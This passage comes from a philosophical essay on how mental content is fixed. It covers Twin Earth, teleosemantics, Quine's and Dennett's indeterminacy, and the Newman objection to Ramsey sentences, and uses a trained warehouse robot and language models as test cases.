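Lewis's interpreter looks at what typically causes a state and what the state leads to, and finds contents that make sense of the whole pattern. Many philosophers think that no pattern inside a thinker is enough to fix content, because content also depends on which things the thinker has been in contact with or on how the thinker's states came about. If they are right, two systems could work in exactly the same way and still believe different things.

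A simple machine shows where these philosophers disagree with Lewis and with one another. Suppose engineers train a neural network to drive a warehouse robot. Whenever the robot's battery charge rises, a program strengthens the connections that led to the rise. Every charging dock in the training warehouse has a yellow panel on the front, and nothing else there is yellow. By the end of training, the network has an internal state, S, that occurs whenever a yellow panel is in view. If the battery is low when S occurs, the robot drives up to the panel and touches it. The engineers then stop the training and move the robot to another warehouse, which has a yellow cupboard. S occurs, and the robot drives up to the cupboard. The robot has made a mistake if S represents a dock, but not if S represents something yellow.

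### Twin Earth and borrowed names

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid people there drink and call "water" is not H₂O. It has a different chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ. Oscar, a man on Earth, has a duplicate on Twin Earth, whom Lewis calls Twoscar. Neither knows any chemistry, and they are internally identical except for the water in their bodies. Yet Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and Twoscar's to XYZ.

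If so, two common assumptions cannot both be true. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, which we can describe without mentioning anything outside the person. The other is that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. Other philosophers drew the same conclusion about belief. On their view, Oscar believes that water falls from clouds, and Twoscar, who has never come across water, believes that XYZ does.

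Saul Kripke's theory of names explains how an outside connection might work. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts it, people who know someone use his name with their friends, who pass it on, and everyone who picks it up intends to use it for the same person. The name refers to the person at the start of this chain. A student who has misunderstood nearly everything about Aristotle can therefore still have beliefs about him, though most of them are false.

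A causal theorist adds to the platitudes the clause that a word or thought is about whatever is at the other end of the right causal chain. Lewis could accept most of this, because Kripke's evidence was ordinary judgements about whom a speaker is talking about, and Lewis used the same sort of judgements to find out what common-sense psychology contains. But according to Stalnaker, Lewis made the causal chain part of the thought's content, so that "Socrates" might mean something like the person from whom our uses of that name derive. For Lewis, the chain matters because speakers tacitly think of Socrates in this way, while for a causal theorist it would matter whatever they thought.

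Language models, which learn words from people's writing, are a test case for this difference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's "Peano" refers to the mathematician if the model belongs to a community that uses the name for him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that this does not follow from Kripke's theory, on which a speaker who borrows a name must intend to defer to its earlier users, something a model without intentions could not do. By contrast, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes two physically identical thinkers with no senses, one on each planet, who refer to different liquids because they exchange words with different people. If language models can refer at all, what they refer to may also depend on the people whose words they learn.

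The warehouse robot has no names, so a causal theorist needs some other kind of connection to settle what S is about.

### What a state was selected or trained to do

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with Joan, who has a state that cats usually cause but that a small fox causes on one occasion. Joan seems to have mistaken the fox for a cat, but because foxes are now among the state's causes, the proposal implies that it represents "a cat or a small fox" and that she has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. By the same reasoning, S represents yellow things in general, and the robot could never be wrong about anything that causes S.

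Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that the problem affects any attempt to work out what a network represents from correlations alone. They also report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for their activity to correlate with outside properties by accident. A large model probably has many states like S.

Teleological theories address the problem by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping it. Something can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even when it can't secrete any. Similarly, a state can have the function of occurring when there is a cat, even if a fox caused it this time. Several of these philosophers count learning as a source of functions,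 so training may give functions to a network's states.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs in the relevant circumstances. He saw a difficulty with some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters also takes them down to oxygen-free mud. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe mud is, but perhaps their function was only to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

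S is in the same position. During training it indicated docks only by indicating yellow panels, and panels only by indicating the yellow light that reached the camera. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. If the robot could also learn to find docks by their hum or their shape, S would not correspond to any fixed list of sights and sounds, so it could represent docks. Since this robot has stopped learning, S has no definite content by Dretske's standard. The requirement looks too strong because it implies that innate senses never misrepresent anything. Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general condition.

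Ruth Millikan paid more attention to the part of the system that uses the state. When a frog sees a small, dark, moving thing, its visual system sends a signal to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. That mechanism exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it normally fed them only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means that food is there. The robot's steering mechanism uses S. During training, that mechanism raised the battery charge only because S coincided with a dock, and a yellow panel with no charger behind it would not have charged the battery. S therefore represents a dock, and driving up to the cupboard is a mistake.

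*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes information, which concerns what causes a state, from use, which concerns what the state causes. Researchers identify content by use when they alter activity in a network and observe how the output changes.

Paul Pietroski objected that Millikan's theory can assign a content far removed from anything the creature responds to. He imagined colour-blind animals called kimu, some of which have a mutation that produces a state in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, such as the rising sun. The climb happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state represents a place free of predators, although the kimu climb to see red.

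Karen Neander's theory avoids this result. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes it as the view that a simple, non-conceptual state represents what it has the function of being caused by. Red things, not the absence of predators, cause the kimu's state. Likewise, a dock causes S by being yellow, not by supplying power, so S would represent something yellow. Neander and Millikan could agree on everything that happened in training and still disagree about whether the robot made a mistake at the cupboard.

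Differences in history can also matter when they leave no trace. Suppose a second team starts with an identical network and puts it through the same trials, but strengthens connections whenever the robot touches a yellow panel, without measuring the battery. In the training warehouse, the robot gains charge when, and only when, it touches a yellow panel, so the program makes the same adjustments and the two networks end up exactly alike. On a theory like Millikan's, S represents a dock in the first robot and a yellow panel in the second.

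Most of this literature concerns belief-like states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). But the approach extends to goals if a desire is for whatever it has the function of bringing about. On that account, the first robot would want charge and the second would want to touch yellow panels, and no test of their behaviour could reveal the difference.

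These theories add the claim that content depends on what selection or training favoured a state for. That claim could hardly be a platitude, since people ascribed beliefs long before anyone had heard of natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories usually aim to describe the real nature of content, and people can recognise beliefs without being experts on their nature, just as they can recognise water without being chemists. Lewisians could accept the more modest commonplace that eyes are for seeing. They could also say, as Lewis did, that a state's role is the one it normally has, so a damaged state can keep its role. But they would have to treat facts about selection as discoveries about the states that occupy the roles, and those facts could not make two robots' states differ in content if the states occupy the same role.

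### How far a role extends

Whether the robots' states occupy the same role depends on whether roles extend beyond the body. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) took the conceptual role of a thought to consist only of the causes and effects that matter to reasoning and decision. Block's conceptual roles are "short-armed", which means they begin roughly where stimuli reach the body and end with its movements. Gilbert Harman's are "long-armed" and include the things a person perceives and acts on. For Harman, part of what makes a concept the concept of red is its involvement in perceiving red objects.

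Long-armed roles extend beyond the speaker's skin, and they have to include distant people and past events. Suppose a traveller from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". On Putnam's view the message is false, even though the traveller sees and touches XYZ. Harman could agree, because he held that a word's role depends on what the speaker normally uses it for. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms, so Harman included in the role of that person's word "elm" its role in the minds of experts. Block pointed out that the roles would also have to include centuries of earlier speakers to explain how we refer to Aristotle. He suspected that Harman would end up rebuilding a theory of reference inside Harman's roles. Dividing those roles at the skin would leave Block's conceptual role on the inside and an ordinary theory of reference on the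 outside.

Block therefore used two factors, a short-armed role and a separate account of reference. The role alone does not determine what a thought refers to, but it explains a good deal. If Block and his twin on Twin Earth are each standing beside a swimming pool when their trousers catch fire, both jump in, although the twin's pool contains XYZ. A single explanation ought to cover both. Block also imagined a tour bus carrying equal numbers of Earthlings and Twin Earthlings, with no relevant differences in their genes or past sensory stimulation. If only half of them have beliefs about water, psychologists would have to attribute the variation to something that has made no difference to anyone's body. Dretske had complained that processing cannot produce content without connections to the world, just as it cannot make ice cream without cream. Block replied that his second factor supplies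 those connections.

The two robots share a short-armed role, in which camera signals lead to S and S helps to produce motor commands. This role does not determine whether S is about docks, panels or patterns of light. Block would need a theory of reference to determine that, and he left open which one. Harman's long-armed role also includes the objects the robot normally dealt with, but each of those was both a dock and a yellow thing, so this role does not determine which of the two S is about.

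Harman's clause would add little to Lewis's platitudes. Lewis's input and output clauses already mention elephants and umbrellas, so his roles are long-armed, meaning that they include things outside the system. The link between red things and the concept of red is just the sort of platitude he had in mind. But Lewis also held that duplicates in different surroundings share beliefs, and how he could hold both views needs explaining.

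### Strawman and the duplicates

Lewis imagined an opponent, Strawman, who believes in a language of thought. He argued that Strawman has to say all content is wide, because Strawman's inner words get their content only from their connections with outside things.

Lewis thought the Twin Earth example only half succeeded. He took "water" to stand for a cluster of conditions: it is a colourless, odourless liquid that supports life, it is a natural kind, it is abundant in the speaker's neighbourhood, and the speaker has heard of it under the name "water". XYZ meets many of these conditions but not all, so ordinary usage does not settle whether it is water. People will readily agree with Putnam that XYZ is not water, but they will as readily agree with someone who says that the water on Twin Earth has a different chemical composition. For some beliefs the example does not work at all. Oscar believes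 that square pegs don't fit round holes, and Twoscar's different surroundings give no reason to deny that he believes it too.

Lewis concluded from two stranger cases of duplication that there must be narrow content as well. A brain in a bottle has the same states as an ordinary person's brain, with the same typical causal roles, but it has only ever been in contact with the computer that creates its virtual world. On Strawman's view, it shares no beliefs with the ordinary person. Donald Davidson's Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. He has had no time to come into contact with anything, so on Strawman's view he has no beliefs. Lewis found both results absurd and thought there must be some good sense in which the brain and Swampman believe what their counterparts believe.

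He then derived wide content from narrow content and acquaintance, his word for being in contact with something directly or through its traces, such as its name. Oscar's belief about water has two parts:

- **Narrow content:** Oscar ascribes to himself the property of having heard, under the name "water", of a liquid that falls from clouds.
- **Acquaintance:** The liquid that Oscar has heard of under that name is H₂O.

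So Oscar believes of H₂O that it falls from clouds. Twoscar ascribes the same property to himself, but the liquid he has heard of is XYZ, so his wide belief is about XYZ. In general, if someone ascribes to himself a relation of acquaintance to something that has property F, and he in fact has that relation to A, he believes of A that it has F.

Lewis's method would give the two robots the same narrow contents, because it assigns contents by what states typically cause and not by how the robots got them. An interpreter might say that each robot wants charge and takes yellow as a sign of it, since each approaches yellow things only when its battery is low. But if a robot would stay pressed against the cupboard until its battery ran out, it might be better to say that both robots want to touch yellow things.

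Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, reply to Lewis that two-factor theories like Block's already include narrow content. They add that Fodor based content on lawlike connections instead of actual contact, and that Swampman's states have the same lawlike connections as his counterpart's. They also suggest that duplicates may share only a disposition to have Oscar's beliefs if given Oscar's surroundings and history. This disposition could explain why duplicates act alike without assuming that they share any content. Lewis, however, thought that Oscar and Twoscar share content in the full sense, because what they share can be true or false. It is true if the stuff the believer has heard of under the name "water" falls from clouds.

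According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea holds that Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he learns from success and failure. Margolis and Laurence doubt that a science of the mind should pay any attention to such creatures. Their objection is fair against anyone investigating the real nature of belief, but it has less force against Lewis, who was defining ordinary words and needed to know how people would apply them.

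### Stalnaker's criticism

Lewis conceded that narrow content depends on the typical causal roles of a person's states, and that what is typical depends on other members of that person's kind. He therefore claimed only that duplicates have the same narrow contents if they live under the same laws of nature and belong to the same kind.

Stalnaker thinks this removes much of the reason for wanting narrow content. Swampman counts as one of our kind only "by courtesy", because he happens to resemble us. Once we count him as one of us, we can credit him with ordinary wide beliefs and desires, such as wanting water when he is thirsty and believing that there is some in the lake. Stalnaker explains what Oscar's and Twoscar's beliefs have in common by what their surroundings have in common.

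Stalnaker also argues that Lewis's account of rationality already depends on the outside world. One of Lewis's platitudes is that people keep acquiring beliefs, mostly true, about the things around them. To apply it, an interpreter has to know what those things are. Stalnaker thinks Lewis needs such causal constraints, because without them almost any beliefs would make sense of a person's behaviour, given suitable desires. Stalnaker keeps Lewis's idea that a person's attitudes have to make sense as a whole, but drops the idea that content is narrow.

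Stalnaker raises a further problem for Lewis's theory of language, which holds that a person's total theory helps to fix the meaning of every sentence in it. A small change of mind would then alter the narrow content of nearly everything the person believes, and two people who disagreed about anything would disagree about almost everything. Lewis could answer that wide contents are more stable. But if wide contents are what explain communication and changes of mind, Stalnaker sees little reason to put so much effort into narrow ones.

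Lewis's concession is especially hard to apply to the two robots, because common sense has no settled way of sorting trained networks into kinds, though it has firm ideas about what is typical of people. If networks with the same wiring belong to the same kind, the robots have the same narrow contents. If networks trained for the same goal belong to the same kind, the contents may differ, because other robots trained to stay charged might have learned in warehouses with docks of many colours.

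### Contents fixed by unfamiliar facts

The theories so far come from thinking about people and animals. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that very different facts could fix the contents of AI systems. They think that what gives words their meaning is contingent even among people. English names depend on causal chains partly because English speakers care who is at the start of the chain. If a community ignored the history of its names and went by descriptions, its names would refer to whatever fit the descriptions.

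GPT-3, an early language model, illustrates the idea. If its output means something, the conventions of English might supply the meaning. But GPT-3 learned from web text collected by an archive called Common Crawl, so perhaps what it means by "snow is white" depends on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text. A system's states might also have unfamiliar contents. For example, a system searching medical, weather and traffic records for the cause of falling lifespans might pick out a factor that no human words describe.

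Such freedom could lead to absurd results. Someone might say that quartz crystals on the upper left side of a pet rock make it mean that it is snowing, because that is how rocks come to mean things. Cappelen and Dever reply that anyone who proposes a new basis for content must explain why it is a basis for *content*. Similarly, creatures without banks or jobs could have a recession because their bartering slowed down, but not because they all needed haircuts. Cappelen and Dever suggest that contents let us assess whether actions and changes of mind are rational. In their main example, an AI system guides the global economy, and its contents are probability distributions over strategies in certain games. These count as contents if they make the best sense of how well the system does its job.

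Lewis could accept much of this test, which resembles his own use of rationality. The platitudes about what beliefs and desires do would apply widely, while those about how people acquire them, such as by seeing elephants or hearing rain on the roof, might hold only for creatures like us. But Cappelen and Dever judge the economic system by what its designers built it to do. By that standard, the two identical robots differ in content, because one team built its robot to keep itself charged and the other to touch yellow panels.

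## The view that content is partly indeterminate and that this is acceptable

The two warehouse robots are identical, yet one team says its robot wants charge and the other says its robot wants to touch yellow panels. Perhaps both descriptions fit both robots, and neither is the single correct one. Several philosophers think the same can be true of people. They still think that people have beliefs and goals and that we can ascribe them truly and usefully, even though the facts leave some questions about them open.

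### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine argued for indeterminacy in language. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter or a dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She checks by pointing at other rabbits and asking "Gavagai?", and the speaker agrees each time. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts still attached to it and a brief stage in its life. So the speaker's answers fit "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" equally well.

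The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part", because an ear and a foot are different parts. But she had to translate the speaker's word for "same" too. If it means "belongs to the same animal as", "yes" is the right answer about two parts of one rabbit. She can keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting her translation of others.

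Quine concluded that translation is "indeterminate in principle relative to the totality of speech dispositions" (quoted in Rawling). Rawling compares this with science, where different theories can account for the same observations. A physicist may still suppose that one of those theories is true, but Quine thought the linguist has nothing further to be right or wrong about. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, explains that Quine took facts about meaning to depend entirely on how people are disposed to behave, so where several translations fit those dispositions, there is no fact about which is correct. Lewis did not share this premise, since he thought the causal roles of inner states also matter.

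Quine's example concerns the parts of sentences. On all three translations, "Gavagai" is true when a rabbit is there. Lewis settled Karl's beliefs before the meanings of Karl's words, so he could accept this kind of indeterminacy and still hold that Karl's beliefs are determinate. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams, 2005) examines formal arguments that go much further. If those arguments are sound, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

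### Two scales for one temperature

Davidson accepted Quine's thesis and found it almost trivial. He compared rival interpretations of a person to different scales for measuring temperature. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that the air has a temperature.

Some statements about temperature hold in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, while others depend on the choice of scale. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 104. But although 20 is twice 10, 68 is not twice 50, so calling one day twice as hot as another reflects only the choice of scale. Davidson, quoted in George's *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (2004), identified "the facts of the matter" with what stays invariant.

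He made the same point about how much people value things. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 work equally well, because multiplying by 15 and subtracting 32 turns one list into the other. Similarly, the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit turns Ann's utilities of 0 for getting wet, 8 for staying dry with an umbrella and 10 for staying dry without one into 32, 46.4 and 50. On a cloudy day, the expected utility of taking the umbrella goes from 8 to 46.4, and that of leaving it from 2 to 35.6. She still takes it, and nobody would say that she now wants something else.

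Davidson thought that an interpreter uses their own sentences to keep track of another person's thoughts, as we use numbers to keep track of temperature. More than one set of sentences might do this equally well.

The comparison with temperature works for utilities because a formula converts one list of utilities into the other. It is less convincing for what people want, since "Ann wants to stay dry" and "Ann wants a soaking" do not look like the same fact stated in two units. Davidson needs a way to convert one interpretation into its rival while preserving everything worth knowing about Ann, and the comparison does not show that there is one.

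### Patterns in noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, agreed with Davidson that Quine was right about indeterminacy, but thought that the comparison with temperature made it look too harmless. His own view of belief begins with prediction. Predicting a chess computer's next move from its physics or its program would take far too long. It is easier to treat the computer as an opponent that wants to win and thinks it ought to get its queen out early.

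*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) describes how to predict something's behavior using what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. According to Byrne, Dennett held that to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

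Dennett used a printed grid to explain how beliefs could be real if this is all they are. The grid has ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, forming five black squares. A program then changes some of the dots at random. Sending the whole grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the program has changed only a few dots, a message that describes the squares and lists the exceptions is shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. With enough noise, the list of exceptions grows so long that describing the squares no longer shortens the message.

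He thought that beliefs and desires describe a person's conduct in the same economical way, with exceptions. But people can describe the same noisy grid in different ways, depending on which dots they count as exceptions. Brown and Jones both know Ella well and ascribe broadly similar beliefs and desires to her, but they differ on some points and so sometimes make different predictions. Suppose they each make a hundred predictions. On eighty occasions they agree and are right, and on six they agree and are wrong. They disagree on the other fourteen, and each is right on seven of those. Each has been right eighty-seven times, and each regards the misses as noise. If there is no pattern in which of them is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve.

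In one of Dennett's examples, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones disagrees, and Brown is right. This need not show that Brown's interpretation is the true one, since Jones may have predicted better on other occasions, such as when Ella chose between steak and lobster. A close look at her brain just before the act would have favoured Brown, but Dennett replied that anyone who looks that closely has stopped using the intentional stance and is predicting from how her brain works. He concluded that there could be two "equally real" patterns in what Ella does, and no deeper fact to decide between them.

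Dennett thought some interpretations were better than others. Someone might try to save a failed prediction by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and so did not believe the gun was loaded. An interpretation with many such excuses is no longer a compact description of her conduct, so by Dennett's test it no longer describes a real pattern.

### Three grades of indeterminacy

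Quine's rabbit and Dennett's Ella involve different kinds of open question, and neither is a case of ordinary vagueness. Indeterminacy of content comes in three grades:

| Grade | What is open | Example | Can more observation settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vagueness** | Exactly where a mental word stops applying | Whether mild affection amounts to love | No |
| **Equivalent rivals** | Which of several assignments is right, when all make the same predictions in every possible condition | Whether a speaker's thoughts are about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts | No |
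| **Diverging rivals** | Which of several assignments is right, when they make different predictions in some conditions | Whether a robot wants charge or wants to touch yellow panels | Sometimes |

Observation can't remove vagueness. Someone could know everything about how a person feels and still be unsure whether to call it love. Observation also can't separate equivalent rivals, because anything that fits one assignment fits the others too. It can separate diverging rivals if someone sets up conditions in which their predictions differ. At the yellow cupboard, for example, a robot that wants charge should eventually give up and look elsewhere, whereas a robot that wants to touch yellow panels should stay.

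Quine, Davidson and Dennett all accepted that rival interpretations can be equally good. Nimtz (2005) points out that the indeterminacy Quine and Davidson had in mind is supposed to remain even with vagueness set aside. Dennett described two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thought the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

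Dennett also accepted that equally good interpretations of a person can make different predictions. He accused Davidson of overlooking this possibility, but saw nothing in Davidson's position that ruled it out. Dennett's example of Brown and Jones, who see different patterns in the same data, shows why observation settles such disputes only sometimes. Each new event can favour one of them, but their records of successful prediction may stay equal however long they continue.

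It can be hard to tell equivalent rivals from diverging ones, because two assignments may differ only about conditions that never arise. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, discusses someone who takes grass to be green and someone who takes it to be "grue", a made-up word that philosophers usually define as applying to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. The two may behave alike all their lives, but Schwarz argues that some possible person in the same state would meet conditions that revealed the difference. Once an interpreter counts what people would do as well as what they do, many apparently equivalent rivals turn out to diverge. Schwarz allows that a few may remain, such as intending to add and intending to perform an operation that differs from addition only for enormous numbers.

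Rival interpretations that make different predictions also matter to arguments about the dangers of AI. In a discussion of jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the intentional stance's success in familiar circumstances gives no reason to expect it to succeed in new ones. A prediction that an AI system will do something it has never done, such as cause human extinction, therefore needs further support, such as evidence about how the system works inside. jbkjr agreed that the stance alone is not enough, but kept it as an account of what people mean by "agent".

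### Beliefs as explanations

Dennett's realist opponents think that he leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Fodor took beliefs to be things in the head, as cells and viruses are things in the body. A realist will say that if Ann takes her umbrella because she believes it will rain, then her having that belief must be some fact about her that helps cause her action. A pattern in her behavior seems unable to do this, because taking the umbrella is part of the pattern. And if a rival interpretation is equally good, her action will have two competing explanations, and no fact will determine which is correct.

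Several readers of a draft of Dennett's paper took him to be saying that beliefs cause nothing. He replied that anyone who finds a reliable predictive pattern has found a causal power, because changing one thing makes a testable difference to another. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window is more likely in New York than in Tokyo to make passers-by believe that lunch is free. The sign's power to draw a crowd depends more on what people take it to mean than on the colour of its letters, so an explanation that mentions their beliefs identifies what makes the difference.

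Realists may still ask why behavior would be so orderly if no inner sentences produced it. Dennett answered that selection and learning can produce systems that follow good rules without containing them. For example, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, but nobody thinks those principles are written inside the bird.

The restaurant example is persuasive because any sensible interpretation of the passers-by includes the belief that lunch is free. It helps less with the fourteen occasions on which Brown and Jones disagree. If Brown explains Ella's choice of steak by a desire that Jones does not ascribe to her, Dennett has to say that the choice is part of one real pattern and noise in another. A realist can fairly complain that this does not explain why she chose steak. Interpretationists can reply that explanations by belief are good wherever the acceptable interpretations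 agree, and that they may agree in nearly every case where people use such explanations.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) tries to bring Dennett's view closer to realism by looking at how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can work out the interpretation. This criterion would count against interpretations that need long lists of special instructions, but two rivals might need equally short programs.

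### Lewis and semantic indecision

Lewis was a realist about the mind who tolerated a good deal of indeterminacy. He observed that there is no exact point at which simmering becomes boiling, and that this is no reason to think boiling is anything more than a physical process. He also thought that when it is vague whether a simple mental word applies, some subtler description definitely does. For example, it may be unsettled whether one person loves another, but definite that he is in a certain mixed state of mind that is hard to describe.

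Lewis thought the indeterminacy was in language. In *Many, but almost one*, Lewis (1999) gave the example of Tibbles, a shedding cat on a mat, with a thousand hairs so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of it. At least 1,001 slightly different things then have an equal claim to be Tibbles. One includes all the loose hairs, and a thousand others each leave out a different one. Nobody has decided which of them the name applies to, and trying to decide would be a waste of time. Lewis called this semantic indecision. It seldom matters, because most of what people want to say, such as that there is exactly one cat on the mat, is true whichever way they might have decided.

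He treated Karl's mind similarly. If several schemes of interpretation tie for best, Lewis wrote, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the schemes conflict. The same holds if it is unclear what kind of creature Karl is and different answers favour different schemes, as may happen with the two robots. People could then ascribe to Karl only the attitudes on which the schemes agree or, more daringly, all the attitudes that any of them assigns. Suppose one scheme has the compulsive thief wanting a scarf and another has him wanting the thrill of taking it, while both have him wanting to leave the shop unnoticed. People following the cautious policy could say only that he wants to leave unnoticed, while those following the daring one could say that he wants all three.

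By 1994 Lewis leaned towards calling the name of a mental state ambiguous if two states occupy its role equally well, just as "the moon of Mars" is ambiguous because Mars has two moons. According to Elliott, Lewis also thought that common-sense psychology contains little that is definite about rare and peculiar cases, because people would gain too little from preparing for them.

So Lewis accepted vagueness and ties between imperfect interpretations, but he denied that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If one interpretation fits a person perfectly, then it has no equivalent rival of the kind Dennett allowed. But Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella each make thirteen wrong predictions, so Lewis could count them as an ordinary tie between imperfect interpretations.

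Lewis disagrees with Dennett about what makes an interpretation correct. Byrne counts Dennett and Davidson, but not Lewis, as interpretivists. Interpretivists hold that someone believes whatever an ideally placed interpreter would judge that person to believe. This account takes belief for granted, because the interpreter's judgements are themselves beliefs. Lewis's definitions would work even if nobody ever interpreted anyone. In a letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis said that his approach resembled Davidson's "without his irrealism and without his emphasis on the interpreter".

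This difference affects what could settle whether Brown or Jones is right about Ella. Dennett thought that someone who examined her inner workings would no longer be taking the intentional stance. For Lewis, beliefs and desires are inner states with certain typical causes and effects, so what caused Ella to order the steak is relevant evidence. If the state that led her to order it typically does what Brown's interpretation requires, and no state typically does what Jones's requires, then Brown is right even though their records are equal. If the inner states fit both interpretations equally well, Lewis would have to agree with Dennett that nothing favours either. He would add that the indeterminacy comes from the words "believes" and "wants", and that Ella's inner state is itself determinate.

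## The view that a Ramsey sentence says little beyond inputs and outputs

Lewis's answer to Dennett depends on what goes on inside Ella. An argument from the philosophy of physics threatens that answer, because it seems to show that a Ramsey sentence puts almost no constraint on what lies between stimulus and response. In that case, Lewis's definitions would be about behaviour after all, like the behaviourists'.

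### Newman's reply to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know what our perceptions are like but know only the structure of their unperceived causes. For example, someone who hears notes of different pitch can infer that their causes form a series ordered by some property corresponding to pitch, without knowing what that property is. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later.

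Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first explained what it is for two things to have the same structure. If you draw a dot for each person in a group, and a line between two dots whenever the people they stand for know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though a dot is nothing like a person and a line is nothing like knowing someone.

On Russell's view, all we can know about the unperceived world is that there is some relation R that gives it a certain structure, W. Newman objected that this is true of any collection with the right number of members. Suppose W is a ring of four, as when four people each know only their two neighbours. A spoon, a comet, a shoe and a lake also form a ring, because in Russell's logic a relation is just a set of pairs, and there is a set that links the spoon to the comet, the comet to the shoe, the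 shoe to the lake and the lake to the spoon. We can know this without examining any of the objects, and we learn from it only that there are enough of them.

Russell might have answered that a list of pairs is not a real relation, but Newman had another example. If four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and W links a to each of the others and links nothing else, then the relation "named by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs and is more than a list. Newman thought it absurd to dismiss such a relation as unimportant when all anyone knows about the relations being ranked is which things they connect.

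In a letter that Demopoulos and Friedman quote in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Russell conceded to Newman that his own statements about structure were "either false or trivial". He said he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that a relation people can perceive, a kind of overlap in space and time, could hold between perceived and unperceived events. Newman had suggested a similar solution, on which we know directly what it is for two unperceived events to be causally next to each other.

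### From Russell to Ramsey sentences

Newman wrote before Ramsey, but Demopoulos and Friedman pointed out in the 1980s that his argument also applies to Ramsey sentences whose only fixed words are observational. Scientists had to discover that matter consists of atoms. But if we replace every theoretical word in physics with a variable, set theory alone guarantees that there are relations satisfying the theory, provided that the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true, and the world contains enough things. Demopoulos and Friedman complained that this would "turn the empirical claims of science into mere mathematical truths".

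Ketland made the argument into a theorem in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004). He considered theories about observable and unobservable things, and divided relations into three kinds: observational relations among observable things, theoretical relations among unobservable things, and mixed relations between the two. To form the Ramsey sentence, he replaced the words for theoretical and mixed relations with variables.

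A model of a theory is any collection of objects and relations that makes the theory true. The objects can be anything, such as numbers. Write D₁ for the objects that play the part of observable things in a model and D₂ for those that play the part of unobservable things. The theorem needs two definitions:

- **Empirically correct:** a model is empirically correct if D₁, with the model's observational relations, has the same structure as the real observable things with their real observational relations.
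- **Cardinality correct:** a model is cardinality correct if D₂ has exactly as many members as there are real unobservable things.

Ketland proved that the Ramsey sentence of a theory is true if and only if the theory has a model that is correct in both ways. (The model must also be "full", which means that every set of pairs counts as a relation.)

One half of the proof is short. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the real things make the theory true. The real things with those relations form a model that matches the observable world and has the right number of members.

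For the other half, start with a model that is correct in both ways. Because it is empirically correct, there is a one-to-one pairing φ between D₁ and the real observable things that preserves all the observational relations. Because it is cardinality correct, there is also a one-to-one pairing ψ between D₂ and the real unobservable things. Now use the pairings to copy each mixed relation M and each theoretical relation T from the model onto the world:

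M* = {(φ(x), ψ(y)) : (x, y) is in M}

T* = {(ψ(y), ψ(z)) : (y, z) is in T}

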